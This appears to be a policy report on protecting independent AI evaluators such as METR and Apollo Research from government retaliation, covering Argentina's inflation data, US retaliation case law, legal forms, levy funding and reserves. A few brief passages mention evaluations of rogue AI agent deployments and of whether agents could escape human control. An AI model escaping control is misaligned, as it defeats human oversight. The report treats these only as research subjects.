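In January 2007, Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the official in charge of the consumer price index. Afterwards, official inflation stayed far below what private economists measured. The gap saved the state money because it owed interest on bonds linked to the official index.

In 2011, Argentina's commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, demanded that private consultancies explain their methods for estimating inflation. He then fined several of them 500,000 pesos each, about $120,000, under a fair-trading law against misleading advertising. He argued that unsound estimates could mislead consumers. The official index was less accurate than the private estimates, though a regulator may have good reason to ask how a firm arrived at a number it sells. That September, a judge investigating one consultancy asked newspapers for the contact details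 of journalists who had reported on inflation.

A fine of this size would equal 0.6 per cent of the example evaluator's annual budget, but it could threaten a consultancy with a handful of staff, and Moreno could impose it again. Some firms stopped publishing their estimates and gave them only to clients.

Opposition members of Argentina's Congress got round the fines by collecting the firms' estimates and announcing the average each month, relying on the immunity that protects legislators' speech. The average also hid which firm had supplied which number. For 2012, this "Congress index" put inflation at 25.6 per cent, compared with an official rate of 10.8 per cent.

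Others measured Argentina's prices from abroad. Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote software that recorded online supermarket prices every day. From late 2007 to early 2011, his index showed inflation of roughly 20 per cent a year, against 8 per cent in the official figures. In February 2012, The Economist replaced the official figures with ones based on this method. A year later, the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data.

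Argentine courts later annulled fines, but the decisive change, as in Hungary, came through an election. The government that took office in December 2015 put Jorge Todesca, one of the economists Moreno had fined, in charge of the national statistics office.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The legal tools are the easiest to apply to AI evaluators. Moreno used a consumer protection law against unwelcome research and demanded that the consultancies disclose their methods. Officials in Texas and at the Federal Trade Commission later made similar demands of Media Matters. An American court would be far less likely to uphold a fine for publishing an honest estimate, but an official could still use such a law to open an inquiry, particularly into an evaluator that sells its tests to commercial clients.

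The ways round the pressure carry over less well, because they depended on material that outsiders could reach without anyone's permission.

| What outsiders want to measure | What they can use without consent | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Election fraud | official results for each polling station | direct observation of the count |
| Public opinion | their own interviews | honest answers from people who are afraid |
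| Inflation | prices in shops and online | very little |
| A released AI model | ordinary paid access, or the model itself if the developer lets people download it | hidden reasoning and details of the training |
| An unreleased AI model and the controls around it | the developer's own statements, and leaks | almost everything |

If a government forced METR to stop working, evaluators abroad could still test released models, just as Cavallo recorded Argentine prices from Massachusetts. But they could not repeat METR's exercise on rogue deployments, which relied on access inside the companies. A developer can also withdraw its consent under government pressure, whereas Russian officials could not withdraw the public's consent to answer pollsters' questions.

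Evaluators are also harder to replace than Argentina's private forecasters, who were numerous enough for legislators to publish a meaningful average that concealed each forecaster's estimate. Only a few groups have studied leading companies' internal models, often one or two per company. If they published a joint report about one company's unreleased model, readers could easily identify whoever had recently had access. Reports that combine findings from several companies, like METR's in early 2026, protect the companies more than the evaluator.

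American evaluators could borrow the Congress index's use of legislative immunity. Members of the US Congress have a similar immunity, so one of them could publish an evaluator's findings in a hearing, which could keep them in public view. This would not release the evaluator from a confidentiality agreement, and the developer could respond by refusing access next time.

The evaluators' strongest advantage is that governments may need them. When Kyrgyzstan's parliament rejected a foreign-agent bill in 2016, legislators who voted against it cited foreign donors' funding for health care, education and farming, according to Heiss and Chaudhry. Kenyan legislators gave similar reasons for rejecting a 15 per cent cap on foreign funding. Officials who worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks or losing control of AI agents similarly have a practical reason to keep skilled testers in business.

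But being useful to the government protects a group's testing more than its publishing. The Kremlin commissioned candid polls and kept them private. CAISI still tests models but no longer publishes its safety reports. An administration could treat independent evaluators the same way, offering them contracts and access if they keep their findings confidential. The evaluators would survive with more money and better access, but the public would learn less.

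Pressure of this kind would be hard to detect from outside. METR has already acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims to preserve its relations with companies, and it could do the same for officials without changing any published number. Levada's practice is a useful model because it told the public what it was withholding. An evaluator could announce its planned tests before running them and later account for any result it does not publish, so that readers would at least know a result was missing.

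## How to tell ordinary enforcement from retaliation

Officials who investigate an AI evaluator may have found a real fault, may want to punish an unwelcome report, or both. Some arguments for closer scrutiny of evaluators deserve an answer, whatever an administration's motives. Outsiders rarely know what officials were thinking, but they can judge an official action by asking six questions about it.

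### The case for closer scrutiny, and the replies

The simplest argument is that tax exemption is a public subsidy. Covington's *Treasury Announces IRS Plans to Revise Form 990* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "public money and tax-exempt status demand public accountability". Ken Kies, the acting IRS chief counsel, added that groups that receive public money or tax-deductible gifts "should be prepared to show who controls the money", according to Fox News' *SPLC indictment builds momentum*.

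This justifies reporting rules that apply to every charity, but not closer scrutiny of charities with unwelcome opinions. Much of the money is already easy to trace because private foundations have to list their grants in public returns. If the example evaluator's American funders are private foundations, anyone can look up the $13 million they give it. Gifts through donor-advised funds are harder to trace. Naming the donors would solve this, but TaxProf Blog's *Updates on Efforts to Improve Nonprofit Transparency* (2026) notes that some laws requiring donor disclosure face First Amendment challenges.

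Voters may also want to know who pays for policy advice. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, has raised the same concern about advocacy and journalism. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. The Examiner's earlier article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, examined the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to cover AI in established newsrooms and gets some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on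 AI risk.

Tarbell's director told the Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. NBC had disclosed, alongside a fellow's work, who paid the fellow and that the Future of Life Institute was one of Tarbell's funders. This is the most useful kind of disclosure because readers see it when they are judging the work. It can't prove that donors had no influence, but it lets readers look for signs of it. The same rule should apply to groups that oppose AI regulation. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises AI safety political committees for secrecy, but also points out that the industry-backed group Leading the Future funds an organisation that almost certainly has undisclosed donors.

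The best-supported argument concerns evaluators' ties to the companies they judge. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, objects in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that investors in AI companies also support the institutions that assess those companies. Some of these ties are easy to confirm. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but that METR has since found donors outside that network, including the Pew Charitable Trusts.

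METR's record shows that an evaluator with such ties can still publish findings that a company dislikes. METR acknowledges on its website that companies give it free access, but evaluators could go further. Each report could list the evaluator's funders, any such help, and the talks about jobs and close family ties of everyone who worked on it. Readers could then decide how far to trust a finding. Only a second evaluator who repeated the test could show whether a tie had changed the result.

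The Foundation for Freedom Online's broadest argument is that an unelected group could gain power over which AI systems companies may build. It compares AI safety to misinformation research, in which it says supposedly neutral experts used ties to government and industry to control speech. Its main example of someone who moved between the two fields is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021, Ovadya suggested to Facebook's Oversight Board that Facebook could delay Donald Trump's posts, or make readers answer comprehension questions before seeing some of them, instead of just banning or restoring his account. Two years later, Ovadya joined a committee advising OpenAI on grants for experiments in letting the public help set AI rules.

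One person's career is weak evidence about a whole field, and the OpenAI programme was meant to give the public more say. METR's best-known tests also examine whether AI agents could escape human control, not which opinions a chatbot may express. The comparison is more useful for identifying a future danger. Evaluators cannot currently stop a company from releasing a model, but a law requiring their approval would give them real power over the industry. Legislators would then have to publish the criteria for approval, let companies appeal and make the evaluators answerable to someone voters can remove, because disclosure would not solve that problem.

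The Foundation for Freedom Online also calls the experts partisan. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. Their politics could affect which risks they choose to study, but critics would still have to find a fault in a particular test.

### Six questions about an official action

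1. **Who started it?** An inquiry that career staff open under published criteria is less suspicious than one that a political appointee requests by name. But politicians also prompt legitimate inquiries. The IRS audited more than three dozen tax-exempt hospitals in 2024 under pressure from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish*.
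2. **Which legal breach do officials allege?** They should be able to name a rule and the facts that break it. "Extremist" and "un-American" describe opinions, not breaches.
3. **Do they treat comparable groups alike?** The right comparison is a group with the same alleged fault and different opinions. If officials accuse an AI safety group of hiding foreign money, the comparison might be an industry-funded think tank with foreign donors.
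4. **Does the timing fit the alleged breach?** An inquiry that follows a late tax return makes sense. One that follows a critical report, or has to finish before an election, needs a better explanation. Timing is weaker evidence against an evaluator that publishes every month, since any letter it receives will arrive within weeks of a report.
5. **Does the penalty fit the breach?** Suppose the example evaluator chose the fixed limit on lobbying and spent $1.2 million in a year, $200,000 over the cap. The normal penalty is a 25 per cent tax on the excess, or $50,000. It would normally lose its exemption only if its lobbying exceeded 150 per cent of the limit over a four-year period.
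6. **May the group correct the fault?** Ordinary regulators usually let an organisation file a missing form or change a practice. Officials who want to silence a group have less reason to give it that chance.

The second and third questions matter most. If officials can prove a specific breach and treat everyone who commits it the same way, the action is probably ordinary enforcement, even if a politician suggested it. If they can't name a breach, or if they act only against critics who commit it, a polite letter and unsuspicious timing are not good reasons to think the action is ordinary enforcement.

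### How US courts test for retaliation

As in the Media Matters case, the hardest part of a retaliation claim is usually proving that the group's speech caused the official action, because officials often act for more than one reason.

The Supreme Court set out how to handle mixed motives in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had declined to renew the contract of Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher, citing his call to a radio station about a dress code for teachers and his obscene gestures at pupils. The Court held that Doyle first had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor. The board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, an employee with a poor record could avoid dismissal by saying something controversial.

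Officials must prove that they would have acted anyway, not just that they could have. If an IRS official showed that the example evaluator had exceeded its lobbying limit, that would prove only that the agency could penalise it. The official would also have to show that the IRS penalised other charities for the same excess.

In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge an arrest as retaliation. Police arrested Russell Bartlett at a festival in Alaska, and he said an officer then taunted him for refusing to talk to them earlier. The Court held that probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, normally defeats such a claim. It allowed an exception where objective evidence shows that police usually don't arrest other people for the same conduct. The Court's example was a critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking at an intersection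 where people often jaywalk.

In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the Supreme Court made the exception to the *Nieves* rule slightly easier to meet. Sylvia Gonzalez, a Texas councilwoman, had searched ten years of local records and found nobody charged under the same law for conduct like hers. The Court said she did not need to find an identical case that police had ignored. An evaluator could do similar research on public enforcement records, but not on confidential IRS audits. The Court has not decided whether the *Nieves* rule covers audits and other civil inquiries. If the rule does cover them, a small filing error could make a retaliation claim much harder to win.

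Winning a retaliation case also may not compensate an evaluator for its losses. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation. An evaluator that won could usually get a court to stop or reverse the action, but it could not collect damages from the official for the donors it had lost.

### Why motive is hard to prove

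Retaliation can be hard to prove because courts generally presume that officials act properly, and because several people may have shaped a decision for different reasons. Judges can also disagree about the same evidence, as they did over the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in 2026.

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The day after Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the refusal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

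It wasn't obvious that the government's treatment of Anthropic was retaliation for speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) distinguishes between punishing a company for what it says and punishing it for refusing to take part in something. But it also finds evidence of hostility to Anthropic's views in the insults of officials, who called the company "woke" and accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

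Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relied on much of the evidence that the six questions cover. Officials had tied the punishment to Anthropic's public statements and acted immediately after one of them. They justified the three measures only with a four-page memo, which they wrote after taking two of them. The penalty also applied to agencies with no role in national security and to contractors' private business with Anthropic.

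Officials also acted in ways that contradicted their stated fear. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested compelling Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. MINT Research (2026) adds that Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, was also negotiating the contract, and that department rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official.

However, the department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Lin's order voided only one designation. Challenges under the other law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against Anthropic in September by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its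 systems and bar Claude from defence work.

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority deferred more to the department's judgment on national security. The majority also read the law as covering "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so the department did not have to show that the company intended harm. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate and deceptive sabotage. The court also found no constitutional violation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

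Anthropic had unusually good evidence of motive, including public attacks by the president and a cabinet member, but still lost one of its two cases. Lin contrasted Anthropic's situation with a 2026 appeals court case about an executive order that contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate national security basis. An evaluator would have a weaker claim than Anthropic's if officials had a more convincing national security reason for their actions.

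### Applying the questions to three cases

The table compares the IRS's delays in processing applications, exposed in 2013, with Senator Cruz's request about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the reported Treasury "blueprint" for revoking tax exemptions.

| Question | IRS delays, 2010–2012 | Request about GovAI, 2024 | Reported Treasury plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | IRS staff in Cincinnati | one senator | aides to the Treasury secretary, according to unnamed sources |
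| Which breach? | none established; staff were checking for political campaigning | failure to register under FARA | partly a "substantial illegal purpose"; the facts alleged against most groups are not public |
| Comparable groups treated alike? | no, staff selected applications by political names | not known | the reported targets are all at odds with the administration; the selection criteria are secret |
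| Timing? | some delays spanned two elections | about two weeks after the 2024 election, around a conference GovAI was hosting | reportedly meant to be largely finished before the midterms |
| Penalty fits? | no, applicants waited without any finding of fault | registration would fit, if GovAI had a duty to register | not known; reports mention revocation and large back payments |
| Chance to correct? | little, because many applicants had no fault to correct | yes, by registering | not known; the normal process allows a protest and an appeal |

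The IRS treated the delayed applicants unfairly, but nobody proved that it set out to punish them for their politics. After a two-year bipartisan investigation, members of the Senate Finance Committee agreed that the IRS had managed the applications badly but disagreed about whether it was politically biased. Unequal treatment can do serious harm even when the motive is unclear. Many of these applicants had no quick way to get a court decision, because Congress did not let social-welfare groups sue over long delays until 2015.

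Cruz's request looks more like ordinary political pressure. He named a law and proposed disclosure as the remedy. His evidence that GovAI acted for a foreign principal was weak, but a senator alone can't punish a group. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court found that a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, urging Amazon to change how it promoted a book on COVID-19 was persuasion, not a threat, partly because she had no power to penalise the company. Cruz's request would become more worrying if the Justice Department acted on it without better evidence, or ignored similar British groups whose views Cruz preferred. The department's response is not public.

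The Treasury plan shows the strongest signs of retaliation, if the reports are accurate. The American Prospect's *Trump Weaponizes IRS Against Liberal Nonprofits* (2026) lists more targets, including MediaJustice, the Private Equity Stakeholder Project and the Service Employees International Union. The Cato Institute says the legal basis for such a wide crackdown is unclear and expects that officials' insults could later be used as evidence of hostility. But without the blueprint, nobody outside the government can check whether officials had evidence of a breach by each group or applied the same standard to conservative organisations.

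Samuel Handwerger, a forensic accountant quoted by Cato, ranked banks closing accounts first among the likely harms to the reported targets, frightened donors second and the cost of audits third, with actual revocation "a distant fourth". Judging whether a penalty fits a breach therefore means counting those losses.

### When a real breach meets a hostile motive

Some of the reported targets may have broken the law. Federal prosecutors have separately charged the Southern Poverty Law Center with crimes, though it hasn't been convicted. *Are Soros ‘Philanthropies’ Violating Tax Law?*, published by NLPC, a conservative watchdog, alleges that the Open Society Foundations spent money illegally and contrary to their stated mission. If investigators proved such a claim, the government could revoke the group's tax exemption under *Mt. Healthy* even if officials disliked the group, as long as it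 showed that it would have done the same to any charity with the same record.

The example evaluator could also be both at fault and a target of hostility. Suppose it overspent on lobbying by $200,000, and a Treasury official who had attacked its reports celebrated when the IRS noticed. If the IRS charged the usual $50,000 tax, the evaluator would have little to complain about, as long as other charities paid it too. If the IRS instead proposed to revoke its exemption over that single year, the official's hostile remarks would matter much more, because the overspending alone would no longer explain the penalty. The evaluator's best response would be to admit the overspending, pay the tax and contest the revocation.

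## Choosing a legal form, funders and location that can withstand pressure

An evaluator needs to settle its legal form, donors and location before any dispute with the government begins, because it can run out of money before it wins. Changing any of them takes months and can look like an admission of fault. No legal form removes every means of pressure, and some forms that protect an evaluator from government make it more dependent on AI developers.

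| Legal form | Pressure it removes | Pressure it adds | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public charity | little, though it can contest revocation in court | loss of tax exemption, limits on lobbying | high, if donors replace developers' fees |
| Project of a fiscal sponsor | the need for its own exemption | trouble at the sponsor or its other projects | depends on the sponsor's rules and funders |
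| University institute | the need for its own exemption, some legal costs | threats to the university's other federal money | weaker if the university has research deals with developers |
| Ordinary or public benefit company | revocation, limits on lobbying | pressure on its clients and investors | low, if developers are its main clients |
| Charity in another country | the IRS's power over its exemption | the host country's rules, US visa bans, FARA | high, but access to American developers is harder |
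| Linked bodies in two countries | one government's power to stop all the work | two sets of rules, and FARA if the foreign body directs the American one | depends on both bodies' funders |
| Statutory body paid by a levy | loss of donors | government control of its board and budget | high, because developers have to pay whatever it finds |

### Charities, fiscal sponsors and universities

Being a charity exposes an evaluator to pressure from the IRS. But foundations can give to a charity without the extra paperwork that a grant to a company requires, and a charity has no investors who can demand a return.

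Nonprofits with the same charitable status can differ in how independent they are from AI developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies and work on standards for them. AVERI and METR are both 501(c)(3) organisations. The Decoder reports that some of AVERI's first $7.5 million came from employees of AI companies, whom Brundage welcomed as people who "know where the bodies are buried". METR refuses such gifts. Accepting them is easier to defend for an organisation that designs audits, as AVERI does, than for one that evaluates a donor's employer.

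A new group can start faster as a project of a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives gifts and handles administration for it. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, began this way and later became a charity itself, as MATS's *Financial Transparency* page records. A sponsored project shares its sponsor's risks. If the IRS revoked the sponsor's exemption over another project, the evaluator would immediately need another sponsor or its own legal entity. Sponsors also usually charge a percentage of income. At 7 per cent, the example evaluator would pay $1.4 million a year, probably far more than running its own accounts would cost. A sponsored evaluator should agree in advance how it can leave with its money, staff contracts and test data.

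A university can pay for a legal defence that a small charity could not afford, as Stanford did for its Internet Observatory. But it also has much more to lose, such as medical research grants, which officials could threaten if they disliked an institute's report. The university's president might then decide the institute was not worth the risk. Public universities also have to answer public records requests, which opponents can use to obtain researchers' emails. A university therefore suits technical work on test methods better than frequent, critical reports on named companies.

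### Companies

In January 2026, Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It said it made the change because it expected demand for its evaluations to keep rising and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). The company also began building products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents.

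The change means the IRS can no longer threaten Apollo's work by revoking a charity's tax exemption. But Apollo now has investors, including the venture firm 50Y, which led its first funding round. It also plans to sell its monitoring tools first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, which could include companies it evaluates. An evaluator might then hesitate to criticise a customer, or be too quick to find a danger that its product addresses. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its research, and philanthropy still pays for its governance work and part of its research.

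Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first of these seats. The board had three seats at the time of the change, so the other two directors could outvote him. Luthien, another AI safety group becoming a public benefit corporation, has created a similar seat but postponed filling it indefinitely. For now, its founders keep control through shares with seven times the normal votes. This makes it hard for investors to change the mission, but officials would only have to persuade or frighten a few people.

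Conversion would be expensive for the example evaluator, because money given to a charity has to stay in charitable use. Apollo's new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, and the nonprofit kept its remaining funds for its own mission. The example evaluator's new company would likewise start without the $8 million reserve and would have to buy its test software from the nonprofit. Foundations funding the company would have to exercise expenditure responsibility, the extra supervision of grants that would also be required after a revocation. Converting to avoid the threat of revocation would therefore bring much of the same harm.

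A company makes more sense for an evaluator that already earns most of its income from fees. Its best clients would be businesses that use AI but don't develop advanced models. According to The Decoder, corporate customers and insurers could push AI companies towards outside audits even if no law required them. If those businesses also paid for the audits, the evaluator would depend less on developers. Officials could still pressure the clients or investigate the evaluator under consumer protection law.

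### Moving abroad or working in two countries

A British charity does not need a US tax exemption, so the IRS cannot take one away. But the most advanced American developers keep their staff, offices and unreleased models mainly in the United States. Apollo, which began in London, opened a San Francisco office in 2026. An evaluator that moved its researchers to Britain would need visas or remote access to do the same work. The visa bans of December 2025 applied to the head of a British nonprofit, among others. The relocated evaluator would also have weaker rights under the US Constitution, and lobbying in Washington could raise FARA questions.

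Britain can also put pressure on evaluators. Its charity regulator can open inquiries, freeze a charity's accounts and remove trustees, and evaluators funded by the AI Security Institute could lose that money. The British government may be friendlier to an evaluator than the American one, but that might not last.

Two linked organisations in different countries can reduce dependence on one government. MATS has an American charity that controls a British company as its only member. This arrangement is simple to run and avoids the main FARA risk, because no foreign organisation directs the American one. But it offers little protection if the American charity is the target. Officials who demanded the charity's records could also ask for any British records it controls, and the British company might have no other source of money.

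Two charities with separate boards, donors and bank accounts would be safer. They could agree to share methods and publish jointly, while each kept the power to continue alone. But neither could compel the other to help, and they might disagree about a finding. They would also pay for two sets of accounts and legal advice. If that cost $300,000 a year, it would be 1.5 per cent of the example evaluator's budget, which seems reasonable for a group of its size but not for one with five employees.

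### The limits of levy funding: the PCAOB

A levy, a fee that the law compels an industry to pay, would solve a basic problem of company-funded evaluation because a developer could not stop paying after a bad report. But a government can keep considerable control over a body that does not depend on its grants. One example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

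Listed companies and securities brokers pay most of the PCAOB's costs through an annual fee. Under the 2002 law that created the board, these fees "shall not be considered public monies of the United States". *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule* (Acito, Asay, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) quotes that provision as evidence that Congress wanted the board's money kept outside the federal budget.

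However, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve both the board's budget and the fee. For 2026 it approved a budget of $362.1 million, down 9.4 per cent from the previous year, and a fee 18.4 per cent lower, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. The White House budget office also applies automatic federal spending cuts to the board. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) put the amount withheld for 2026 at $20.6 million, though money withheld in one year becomes available in the next. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has since adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. That would be about an eighth less than in 2025.

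The SEC also controls the board's membership, and a 2010 Supreme Court ruling lets it remove members without giving a reason. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* (2025) describes three overhauls in less than ten years, under SEC chairs of both parties. In 2017, Jay Clayton, who now chairs the White House's AI task force, replaced all five members as their terms expired. When the SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, SEC chair Gary Gensler told the other members they could reapply for their seats. After Erica Williams resigned in July 2025, current SEC chairman Paul Atkins said he wanted to fill all five seats with people who would restrain spending.

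By the end of January 2026, four of the PCAOB's five board members were new. *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, by the law firm Parker Poe, reports that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of EY, one of the firms the board inspects. Parker Poe expects auditors to face milder inspection reports and fewer enforcement cases.

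The new board has proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would require the largest audit firms to have an outside expert assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its new strategy directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to Umesh. An AI regulator with the same priority might pay little attention to a dangerous weakness that had not yet harmed anyone.

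Atkins has a reasonable case for controlling the board's money. He said the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), and called SEC oversight a check on the board's considerable power over audit firms. Critics had complained for years that the board's salaries were far above those at federal agencies. A compulsory fee needs some public control, but when the SEC controls both the budget and the board, each new administration can change how strictly the board oversees audit firms.

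In May 2025, the House also passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, transferred its duties to the SEC within a year and ended the fee. The Congressional Budget Office estimated savings of $771 million. Acito and colleagues called these savings illusory, because the SEC would need similar fees to do the same work. They also argued that the SEC's existing powers let it reach any budget goal it chose.

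On 19 June 2025, the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, decided that the proposal would need 60 votes instead of a simple majority. Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, judged that it would almost certainly not get them. The board's defenders argued that its levy was separate from the federal budget, which may have helped. But the board survived because of a Senate procedure, and within months the SEC had changed the board's leadership and cut its budget anyway.

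An AI evaluator paid by a levy would be safer if the law set the fee by a formula and several institutions each appointed part of the board. The 2010 ruling limits how far Congress can protect board members from removal. A government could also use a levy to pay independent evaluators without running them, but it would then have to decide which evaluators qualified, which would give it a new means of pressure.

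### Spreading the sources of money and building reserves

Capping each funder's share limits the damage if one leaves. Suppose one foundation gave the example evaluator $9 million a year. If it left, the reserves would fill the gap for less than 11 months. With a 25 per cent cap, no funder could give more than $5 million, so the reserves would cover the loss of any one funder for at least 19 months. But the evaluator would have to replace the other $4 million or do less work.

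When a few donors dominate a field, capping each donor's share of income can force an evaluator to turn down a lot of money. Under a 25 per cent cap, Epoch AI would have had to raise another $68 million elsewhere to accept its $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in a single year. A small evaluator should therefore phase in a cap over several years, or apply it only to the money that pays for published assessments.

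A cap also needs to cover where donors' wealth comes from. Five foundations that all hold shares in AI companies could cut their grants in the same month. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Berger's projection of new giving is based on an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy and will pay out a tenth of it each year. If the shares lost half their value, giving would halve too, perhaps just as a crisis at an AI company made outside tests more urgent.

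Refusing gifts from AI company employees has a drawback too, because the sums could be large. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that their pledges were worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. METR bans gifts from AI company employees, so it cannot accept this money while the founders work at Anthropic. An evaluator that cannot afford such a strict rule could use employees' gifts for general research but not for any work on their employer, though readers might not trust the separation.

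Reserves protect against more kinds of shock than a funder cap does, but they take money away from current research. The example evaluator would need four years to raise its reserve from $8 million to $10 million if it saved $500,000 a year. Some donors also dislike giving to a charity that holds a lot of cash. The evaluator should keep the money in at least two banks, because a reserve is useless if its only bank closes or freezes the account.

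### Disclosure and the separation of lobbying

Publishing donors' names makes it harder for officials to claim that an evaluator hides foreign or industry money. Epoch AI lists gifts of $70,000 or more. MATS goes further by publishing its bylaws, tax-exemption application and conflict-of-interest policy. It also estimates the value of non-cash gifts, including $120,000 of OpenAI products in March 2026. If METR published a similar estimate for the free model access it gets from AI companies, that would help readers judge how much it depends on those companies.

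Hostile officials can also use disclosures to choose which donors to pressure. Individuals have more reason to fear this than large foundations, whose grants are already public. An evaluator can disclose only donations above a threshold, as Epoch does, and tell donors the threshold before they give. If a large donor insists on anonymity, the evaluator should consider refusing the money, because a leak would do more damage than disclosure.

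An evaluator can separate its lobbying from its evaluations more easily than it can separate its funding from them. A related social-welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, though donors cannot deduct their gifts to it. The example evaluator could move its policy work to such an organisation, which would have its own staff and bank account and a mostly separate board. This would make the evaluator's charitable exemption easier to defend and keep its joint tests with Britain's AI Security Institute apart from campaigns. But critics could still treat the two as one group, especially if they shared a name or a director.

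An evaluator that rarely lobbies may not need a second organisation. It can still answer a congressional committee's written request for technical advice, which does not count as lobbying. It would lose the chance to campaign for a law requiring outside tests, but other policy groups could do that.

### Protecting the findings

Publication rights matter most when a report is unwelcome, so an evaluator should settle them, including who may request redactions and by when, before it sees any results. Under a framework that Apollo Research published in September 2026, an evaluator assesses specific claims inside an AI company and reports on them publicly. But some developers will refuse these terms and give access to a more accommodating evaluator.

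Partners can keep an evaluator's methods and results available after it closes by holding copies. A university abroad could hold the evaluator's test designs, software and published data, with a licence to continue the work. To guard against attempts to bury a report, the licence should take effect automatically if the evaluator dissolves or cannot operate for a set period. A charity can usually give such a licence to another charity for free, whereas a company would normally have to pay a fair price, as Apollo did.

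A partner may not be able to hold copies of everything. Under METR's confidentiality rules, for example, it would need the developer's consent to hold the evidence behind METR's most sensitive findings. Shared test questions could also leak, and developers could train models on them, which would make later scores misleading. The partner should keep unused questions encrypted and record who opens them, though officials in its own country could still demand the files.

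A legal defence fund can spread the cost of an investigation across many groups. If fifteen evaluators each paid $100,000 a year, the fund would collect $1.5 million a year, enough for the audit, appeal and trial assumed for the example evaluator. Media Matters' dispute cost about $9 million a year, so a single year of a dispute on that scale would use up six years of contributions. A campaign against the whole field would also produce several claims at once. Members should therefore agree in advance on a limit for each case, and on whether the fund pays for an evaluator that did break the law.

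### The example evaluator in a combined shock

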